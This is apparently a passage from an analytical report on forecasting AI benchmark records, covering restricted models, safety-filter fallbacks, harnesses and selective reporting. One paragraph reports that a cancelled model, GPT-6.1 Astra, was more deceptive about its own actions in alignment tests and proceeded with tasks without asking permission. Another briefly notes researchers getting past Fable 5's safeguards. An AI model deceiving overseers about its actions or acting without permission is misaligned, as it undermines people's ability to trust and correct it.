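Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its record-setting models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. The analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the highest ratio, which comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6. Two months at about 4.3 times the old rate equals about 8.6 months at the old rate.

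The model was 6.6 months ahead of the old trend, not 8.6, because two of those months had already passed. The same analysis also includan estimate from Anthropic's graph, where a rise of about eight points equals roughly six months of ordinary progress and a lead of four months. Anthropic warned that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

*How good is Mythos?*, a more sceptical analysis, uses only public data and compares Mythos Preview with every developer's models. The table lists its estimates alongside the others.

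| Source | Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | about 4 to 6.6 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | The same, with SWE-Bench Pro and other changes | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | SWE-Bench Pro alone | 3 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | SWE-bench Verified alone | 10 |
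| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity tests, May 2026 | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index, June 2026 | 7 (3 to 13) |

Much of the disagreement about general ability comes from which developers' models are used to define the trend. A developer that catches up with its rivals jumps above its own trend without moving the frontier much. For a question about the best score by any developer, the estimates of one or two months are therefore more relevant than those from Anthropic's index.

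The ten months on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence of ability. Scores there had hardly risen for nearly a year, so the fitted trend was almost flat, and a large rise equals many months of progress at that rate. Flawed tasks and memorised fixes also affect scores on that benchmark. The three months on SWE-Bench Pro are better evidence, although memorisation may have contributed there too.

The May estimate for cybersecurity relied on tests by Microsoft and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and at least some of those tests used the early version of Mythos Preview. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, the Institute's harder simulated network attack. The version that partners received in April later completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's index includes results from the April version, so its estimate of how well models exploit software weaknesses is the better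 one, though its interval is very wide.

The choice of date also matters. *How good is Mythos?* notes that its trend lines use the announcement date for Mythos Preview but the dates of general availability for other models. A lead of one or two months would disappear if it were measured from 9 June. Fable 5, released that day, was only about half a point above Epoch AI's trend line for general ability, or roughly two weeks ahead. This comparison makes the trend look slightly more accurate than it should, because Epoch AI's data for the line ran to June 2026. Even so, someone forecasting general ability under the narrowest rule could have ignored Mythos Preview in April and still made a roughly accurate forecast for June.

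One jump also doesn't establish a faster trend. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7's score on the company's own index was back on the earlier trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Treating a restricted model as a separate, uncertain event is therefore safer than assuming faster progress for every model.

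### Adding a restricted model to the forecast

Let F(s) be the chance that the best generally available model scores s or less by the deadline. Let r be the chance that a developer announces a restricted model in time, with a score that the question accepts, and let G(s) be the chance that this model scores s or less. If the restricted model's arrival and score are independent of the other scores, then

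P(best ≤ s) = F(s) × [(1 − r) + r × G(s)].

The best score is s or less only if every generally available model scores s or less, which has probability F(s), and no restricted model scores above s. The second condition holds if no restricted model appears, which has probability 1 − r, or if one appears and scores s or less, which has probability r × G(s).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the best generally available model has a median score of 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a restricted model would have a median of 80% with the same spread, and r is 30%. For s = 75%, F(s) is 0.841 and G(s) is 0.159, so

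P(best ≤ 75%) = 0.841 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.159) = 0.63.

Counting restricted models raises the chance of a score above 75% from 16% to 37%. The 90th percentile rises by six points, but the median rises by only 2.5 because most of the time no restricted model appears.

Assuming the scores are independent is as doubtful here as it is when taking the best of several public models. If only the two models' scores are correlated, even perfect correlation lowers the example's median only from 72.5% to 72.4%, because the restricted model is usually far enough ahead to set the record anyway.

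Dependence matters more if it affects r. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its large increase in capabilities, so restricted models are probably more likely when progress is fast. A forecaster can account for this by applying the formula separately to a fast and a slow scenario and averaging the probabilities. Suppose the two scenarios are equally likely. In the fast one, the medians are 73% for generally available models and 83% for a restricted one, and r is 50%. In the slow one, they are 67% and 77%, and r is 10%. With a standard deviation of 4 points in each scenario, the average r and the overall spread of the scores match the first example.

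| Illustrative forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted models excluded | 63.6% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 16% |
| Included, independent | 64.7% | 72.5% | 82.4% | 37% |
| Included, more likely when progress is fast | 63.9% | 71.8% | 84.1% | 37% |

This kind of dependence widens the distribution at both ends. The chance of more than 75% barely changes, but the chance of more than 85% rises from 5% to 8%.

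There is little data for choosing r. In the two years to December 2026, there were two prominent cases in which a developer announced a model well ahead of anything the public could use: o3 and Mythos Preview. If such announcements arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months is about 40%. The forecaster should lower this estimate if the developer might not report the benchmark in question. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave no FrontierMath score, so that announcement would not have affected the outcome of a question on FrontierMath.

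Including the later Mythos models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, hardly changes the best score on most benchmarks, because each shares an underlying model with a Fable version that anyone can use. A forecaster who expects a restricted model to reach the public before the deadline should include its release in F and leave it out of r, to avoid counting it twice.

When scores are near a benchmark's ceiling, the forecaster can instead include the restricted model in the simulation. Each run adds the model with probability r, draws its score under the same ceiling as the other models, and keeps the highest score.

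### Previews, suspensions and internal models

A preview version can differ from the model that users eventually get. Epoch AI treated the early and April versions of Mythos Preview as separate models, and a forecasting question can also distinguish between versions by accepting scores only from the one users have. Otherwise a developer could set the record with a version that nobody outside the company ever receives. But a strict rule could exclude a sound score because of a trivial update, so someone still has to judge whether the differences between versions matter.

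Fable 5 raised a different problem, because Anthropic withdrew it three days after launch. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

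A question about the best generally available model "as of 30 June" would therefore have had two defensible answers. If a model counts once it has been released, the answer is 80.3%. If the public must be able to use it on that day, the answer is 69.2%, the score of Opus 4.8. The frontier score can fall under the second reading but not under the first. For a question about restricted models, the answer would have been 80.3% under either reading, because Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations after the government gave approval on 26 June.

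Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 before bringing it back. The classifier sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that it would block harmless requests more often during routine coding. The launch score of 80.3% may therefore be a little too high for the version available from July.

Unreleased models are even harder to account for. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A model without a published score can't settle a question under any of the three rules. But the report is a reason to raise r for a question that accepts restricted models, and to raise the upper end of F for one with a deadline well into 2027. How far to raise them is unclear, because the report gives no benchmark scores and some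 of these models may never be released. For a deadline at the end of December 2026, a small adjustment is enough.

### What surveys and markets have asked

AI Digest's survey for 2025 counted any AI system, released or not, that operated within realistic deployment constraints and had no unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison. OpenAI announced o3, before releasing it, while the survey was open. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain that the survey listed o3's FrontierMath score as unconfirmed because nobody knew whether the run had cost more than paying humans to do the work. They rejected its 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, and neither decision was based on o3 being unreleased.

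The announcement raised forecasts substantially. On FrontierMath, o3's reported score exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, and later respondents forecast much higher scores. Under a rule that required general availability, the best score at the end of 2024 would still have been 2%, and the announcement would have been only an indication of future scores.

The survey for 2026 kept almost the same rule. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a closing date of 25 January, ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies a question from the survey. The question again has no test of public availability, but it resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports, so a restricted model can determine the result only if Epoch AI publishes an index score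 for it. The resolver may also include a model "released in 2026" that Epoch AI evaluates after the year ends, but the question doesn't define whether giving a model to vetted partners counts as a release.

A public model's best score can also come from a harness that only its developer has. Traders argued over such a score in the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini using OpenAI's own harness, more than double Epoch AI's result. One trader thought the score was meaningless when compared with scores from other setups. Another replied that the market was about AI systems, including their harnesses. The survey's wording favours the second view, since it allows any harness that meets the limits on cost and fairness.

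By contrast, Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* counts a model only if users in at least the US can reach it without a waitlist, through an API (a connection for software developers) or a consumer product. The model must also match Mythos Preview on three of five coding benchmarks. Scores must come from the official leaderboards rather than from developers, so Fable 5's launch scores would not have been enough.

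However, the market resolves immediately, without any scores, if Anthropic releases Mythos Preview itself or a model that it presents as an equal or better successor. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, which seems to meet that condition and would resolve the market as June 2026. At one stage traders gave June a 20% chance and November or later 37%. A forecast based only on how quickly developers would submit scores to leaderboards would have missed this condition.

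Some questions leave eligibility entirely to the resolution source. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* uses the Humanity's Last Exam ranking on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. A restricted model counts if the Center lists it, and the Center presumably needs access to test it. The forecaster should therefore check whether the dashboard has included restricted models before, and set r close to zero if it hasn't.

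A question writer can prevent most of these disputes with a few lines. For a question about what the public can use, the lines might be: "A model counts if any adult in the US could use it through an API or consumer product, without vetting or a waitlist, at some time before the deadline. A later suspension does not disqualify it. The score must come from a version that was available on those terms." For a question about what is technically possible, the first line could instead include any model whose developer or an independent tester has published a score by the deadline, even if the model has no outside users.

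## Choosing among several scores for the same model

Vals AI, an independent tester, published scores of 93.18% and 55.56% for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of the questions. The higher score includes a weaker model's answers to the blocked questions, while the lower score counts every blocked question as a failure, so both are correct. A forecaster has to specify which score they are predicting, even if the forecasting question already specifies whether restricted models count.

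### How testers handled Fable 5's filters

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The API, which most testers use, refuses them by default, but testers can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

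Vals AI turned fallback on and also published scores without it. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index hardly changed, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without, but its rank on GPQA Diamond dropped from second to 94th without fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) published only a single score that included the fallback answers, 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over.

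ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all prompts to the model for 30 days and ARC Prize did not want to share its private puzzles. Its *Results* now lists Fable 5 scores for the first two ARC-AGI sets, but not for the third.

Anthropic's system card lists Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in separate columns, and Fable 5's scores include fallback. On SWE-Bench Pro, the card lists Fable 5 at 80%, so the 80.3% that some news reports gave was Mythos 5's score. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. Many rows have a score for only one model. For Humanity's Last Exam, the card lists only Mythos 5's score, 59.0% without tools, which wouldn't count in a question about public models.

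Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5 on its text-only version of that exam, six points below the score in Anthropic's table. Opus 4.8 also scored lower at Artificial Analysis, by about four points, so most of Fable 5's gap seems to come from differences between the two tests. The filters probably explain only about two points of it.

### Calculating a blended score

Let b be the share of tasks that the filters block, F the main model's pass rate on the other tasks, and O the fallback model's pass rate on the blocked ones. Then

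score with fallback = (1 − b)F + bO

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − b)F.

The two scores differ by bO, the share of questions the filters blocked (b) times Opus 4.8's accuracy on those questions (O). On GPQA Diamond the difference is 37.6 points, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, even if Opus 4.8 answered every one of those correctly. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. Counting refusals as failures therefore caps the score at 1 − b, or roughly 60% here, however good the underlying model is.

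A forecaster usually knows each model's overall pass rate but not its pass rate on the blocked tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how much this matters. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Using the overall pass rates, the formula predicts

0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%.

Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's 88.0% on the trials it finished alone, Opus 4.8 passed only about 70% of the trials it took over. The blocked tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to pick up work that another model had started. Chance could account for a point or two.

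Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) provides a second estimate from the same benchmark. Fable 5.1 needed the fallback on 23 of 267 tasks. It scored 85.02% with the fallback and 79.03% when Vals AI counted those 23 tasks as failures. So 16 of the 23 must have passed, again 70%, compared with 86% of the rest. On SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks needed the fallback, the two scores were 22.90% and 10.69%, so the pass rate was 16% on the assisted tasks and 42% on the others. For coding tasks, a forecaster without better evidence could set O about ten points below the fallback model's overall score.

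The blocked share, b, varies widely between benchmarks. Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded it on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam and 2% of those in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, which the filters treat as a cybersecurity task. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench. If b were 100%, the blended score would be the same as Opus 4.8's.

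Published shares of blocked tasks also need checking against the scores. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of tasks, the reported blocked share, the combined score would be 21.0%. The 22.0% score implies that it took over about 15%. The 35% may refer to something else, such as the share of tasks with any refusal.

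A filter can also change after a model's release. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE after Anthropic re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, down from 65.5% at launch. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score barely moved on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services. The drop on APEX-SWE is about half the gap between the original Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so the new classifier would have had to divert roughly half the tasks to Opus 4.8 if those tasks were typical. It may have diverted fewer if the handover caused failures.

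Uncertainty about b, the share of tasks blocked, matters more when refusals count as failures than when the fallback's answers count. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to pass 90% of the tasks it handles itself, and its fallback to pass 75% of the blocked ones. Raising b from 10% to 30% lowers the blended score from 88.5% to 85.5%, and the score with refusals counted as failures from 81% to 63%. In a simulation, the forecaster should draw b from a range based on the blocked share for the developer's latest filtered model on the same benchmark.

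### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The harness can matter more than the filters. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, which the model scored in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps whatever notes the model selects. The adapted version, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when it gets long (compaction).

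OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% and used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that a test without these settings doesn't measure what customers get, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both.

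ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the fairest way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It later decided to report scores from both the standard and the adapted harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one better shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

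The choice of harness even changes which model is ahead. thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness and 97.7% in the provider's adapted harness. Fable 5.2 therefore beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points in the standard harness and loses by about two in the adapted one. ARC Prize's results table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which shows each model's higher score and doesn't name the harness. A forecasting question that refers only to "the score on ARC Prize's website" would be ambiguous.

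Mixing harnesses also distorts trends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that model with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, while the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the standard harness, the gain was 3.0 logits in under two months, which is very fast, but the mixed comparison gives a gain of 9.4 logits.

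### When a tester changes its harness

Switching only the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Weaker models tend to depend more on the harness.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its own harness for this benchmark, including the test environments and token limits. It retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from the new version. A trend line that used both versions would make part of the gain from the upgrade look like model progress.

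Developers change harnesses too. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic switched from the Terminus-2 harness to mini-SWE-agent because Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often at the second-highest effort setting. The safest remedy is to use only scores from after such a change or, as with METR's new tasks, to compare models tested both before and after it.

### Effort, attempts and budgets

The effect of the effort setting depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, with its best result at high effort, two steps below the maximum. Effort also matters little on a saturated benchmark. On the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium and above.

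Limits on a run can lower a score by much more. When Deng and colleagues introduced SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks. Scale AI's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. Some runs on the leaderboard had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. This difference probably explains most of the increase. If so, looser limits also account for part of the benchmark's rapid rise to 80.3%.

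Developers can also give a model more help. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Tools raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 59.0% to 64.5%. On 166 ProgramBench tasks, it scored between 84% and 93%, depending on whether it had one episode or up to five, each with up to a million tokens of context.

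Anthropic averages most of its scores over five trials. Averaging doesn't change the score a forecaster should expect, but counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises it. Publishing only the best of five complete runs would raise it much less, by about one point for a model that averages 90% on 500 tasks.

### Developer-reported and independent scores

A developer's score is usually available on launch day, and it may be the only score for a restricted model. Developers also know how to get the best performance from their own models. Outside testers can get scores that understate a model's ability because the company hosting it cuts answers short or returns errors. Epoch AI found that such problems particularly affect new models, which are usually the ones being forecast. In an extreme case, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point gap on one benchmark between its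 own API and a standard one.

The main argument against developers' scores is that developers choose the test conditions and can change them with each release, while an independent tester can run every model the same way. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a run of current models by the benchmark's own team because the results didn't come from the AI companies, but pointed out that the team rarely updates its leaderboard.

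Independent scores are often, but not always, lower than the developer's. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the same 95% as Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, but 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Anthropic reported 84.3%. Both figures include fallback. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, while Scale AI measured 59.1% and the Center for AI Safety 50.5%. The Center for AI Safety uses Terminus-2, the harness that Anthropic dropped on Terminal-Bench because of its timeouts, so time limits may partly explain the Center's lower score.

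The same model can get different scores even with the same setup. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench's leaderboard measured 81% for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic measured 83% with the same harness and effort setting. When a forecasting question depends on a gap of one or two points, the answer can therefore change with who runs the test.

Independent sources can also be slow or change their methods. The top score on Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the leaderboard has no Fable or Mythos model. Someone forecasting its top score has to estimate whether Scale AI will test newer models before the deadline. A model's score on a composite index can also change after it is first published. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and 62 in September, and Vals AI's index had it at 75.15% on launch day and later at 66.54%, probably because the tests that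 make up each index changed.

An independent source that uses one harness and has a record of testing new models promptly is better for tracking progress over a year or more. A developer's score is better for questions that close within weeks of a launch, or questions about the most a model can do. When the resolution source is independent but only a developer's score exists, the forecaster can estimate the independent score from the gap between the two sources on models both have tested. For GPT-5.4, the Center for AI Safety's score is 0.29 logits lower than OpenAI's. Applying the same drop to Fable 5's reported 80% gives about 75%. This estimate relies on a gap measured on only one model, so the forecaster should allow for an error of several points either way.

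The table shows how each choice usually moves the median forecast.

| Choice | Effect on the median | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use fallback answers instead of counting refusals as failures | Up, by a lot where filters block many tasks | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond: 55.6% to 93.2% |
| Test the model without its filters instead of with fallback | Up | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 84.3% to 88.0% |
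| Count only the tasks that the main model completed alone | Usually up | Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam: 22.0% to 22.8% |
| Use the version with a stricter filter | Down on affected tasks | Fable 5 on APEX-SWE: 65.5% to 54.8% |
| Use the developer's harness instead of a standard one | Usually up | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% to 100% |
| Raise the effort setting | Usually up, but little near saturation | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard harness: 17.5% to 62.7% |
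| Loosen limits on turns and cost | Up | GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro: 23.3% to 41.8%, probably mostly for this reason |
| Allow tools or a team of agents | Usually up | Mythos 5 on BrowseComp: 88.0% to 93.3% |
| Average several runs instead of using one | None, but the distribution narrows | Five trials in most of Anthropic's tests |
| Count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds | Up | GPT-5 on FrontierMath: 29% to 46% with 32 runs |
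| Use an independent score instead of the developer's | Usually down | GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro: 57.7% to 50.5% at the Center for AI Safety, but 59.1% at Scale AI |

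## Allowing for scores that are never published

A forecast of a published score combines an estimate of what the model would score with the probability that someone will publish the score before the deadline. If a model has a 20% chance of scoring above 75%, and such a score has an 85% chance of being published in time, the chance of a published score above 75% is 17%.

Let F(s) be the chance that the model would score s or less, and v the chance that its score appears in time. If v is the same for high and low scores, the chance that the model has no published score above s is

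1 − v × (1 − F(s)).

To forecast a frontier score, the forecaster multiplies this figure across all eligible models, assuming they are independent. The same method applies to a restricted model that may never appear. However, v usually depends on the score, which is harder to handle.

### How scores go missing

A developer can retire a benchmark. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July, after a second audit, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation and didn't name a replacement. It advised developers to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully, but didn't say it would stop reporting its own scores.

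When one developer stops reporting scores on a benchmark, others may continue. Anthropic reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April and 95.5% in June, so OpenAI's decision to stop hardly affected questions about the frontier score. But it removed the most likely source for resolving a question about the score of OpenAI's next model.

Independent testers retire benchmarks too, sometimes faster. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of its index between May and November 2026. The first version included a set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced them with DeepSWE, another software engineering test, because some models had copied fixes from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change raised the score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool from 65 to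 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. DeepSWE stayed in the index until October. A forecast of the index made in May would therefore soon have been compared with scores from a different set of tests.

Benchmarks are more likely to be retired as scores approach the ceiling. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which several models had already passed 90%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) finds that saturated benchmarks appear less often in recent reports on frontier models. A forecaster should therefore use a lower v when predicting when scores will reach 95% than when predicting when they will reach 60%.

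A developer can also omit an unflattering result. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can make rivals' models look better. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July, Anthropic's models had held the record for about three months. This timing is weak evidence of a strategic motive, because the audits are enough to justify both decisions. Still, a developer is probably less willing to keep using a flawed benchmark when its models are behind on it.

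A developer has another reason not to publish a result if it reveals a dangerous capability. In practice, though, developers may be more likely to withhold details than scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a reporting checklist. It suggests that some developers may leave out examples because the examples could reveal security-relevant information.

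A score can also go unpublished because the developer cancels the model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want, it was more deceptive about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

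OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so someone forecasting its coding score could have judged its ability correctly and still never seen a result. If the question was about OpenAI's next flagship, the relevant score became GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI and Anthropic released roughly a dozen flagship models in 2026, so one known cancellation suggests a rate of 5% to 10%. The cancellation probably removed a high score, whereas selective reporting usually removes low ones.

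Delays matter most for models released close to a deadline. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) puts the lag between a model's release and independent tests at weeks to months. If a tester takes between two and ten weeks, with every length of time in that range equally likely, a model released three weeks before the deadline has a one in eight chance of getting a score in time.

Sometimes an evaluator can't run a test, or declines to, as ARC Prize did with Claude Fable 5. Some tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and developers are removing these from their APIs, according to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026). The frontier models in that study provided the probabilities only when reasoning was turned off or kept to a minimum.

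A missing score often can't be replaced with another tester's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs it examined had results from only one party. That figure includes obscure models as well as famous ones, so it overstates the problem for frontier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that, in its table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, popular models had more scores on popular benchmarks.

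### Evidence of selective reporting

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta could see all their scores and publish only the best. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

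LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was noise. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

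Private testing is less of a problem if the developer releases the variant that earned the score, because users at least get the model that was tested. Meta did not do this with Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta submitted an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the public model.

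The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still let developers test several variants privately. But a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and a pre-release score stays preliminary until the public model has enough new votes. Those votes should remove much of the luck in the original score.

Selection probably inflates scores less on a fixed benchmark, because variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks. For 27 equally good variants, the best score is too high by about

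2.0 × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of fine-tuned models. It was 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.94 on MMLU. With a true score of 80% on 500 tasks, those correlations would inflate the best score by 2.8 and 0.9 points respectively.

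Most narrow leads are doubtful even before allowing for model variants that were tested privately and never published. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were too small to be statistically significant.

Even when every developer publishes every score, a record is somewhat inflated, because the top model has usually been lucky in which tasks the benchmark includes. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing a random sample of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, they estimated inflation of 0.9 points for two models tied at 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. A forecaster projecting future records from past ones needn't subtract this amount, because the next record will probably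 benefit from luck too. The correction matters when the forecast is about a new set of tasks.

Developers can also choose among prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compared each model's published score with its scores on a range of plausible prompts. For most models, the published score was above the median across those prompts. Developers needn't intend this, since they may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

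These studies measure selection among variants, models and prompts. They don't show how often frontier developers run a coding benchmark and leave out the result, so a forecaster has to try several assumptions about that rate.

### How much a publication threshold changes the average

Suppose a model's true score has a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and the developer publishes only scores of 68% or more. The threshold is a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so the developer publishes 63% of the time. The mean published score is

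70 + 6 × 0.377/0.631 = 73.6%,

where 0.377 is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold and 0.631 is the chance of publication. The scores that stay hidden average 63.9%.

The size and direction of the bias depend on what the developer holds back.

| What the developer publishes | Chance of publication | Mean published score |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 100% | 70.0% |
| Only scores of 68% or more | 63% | 73.6% |
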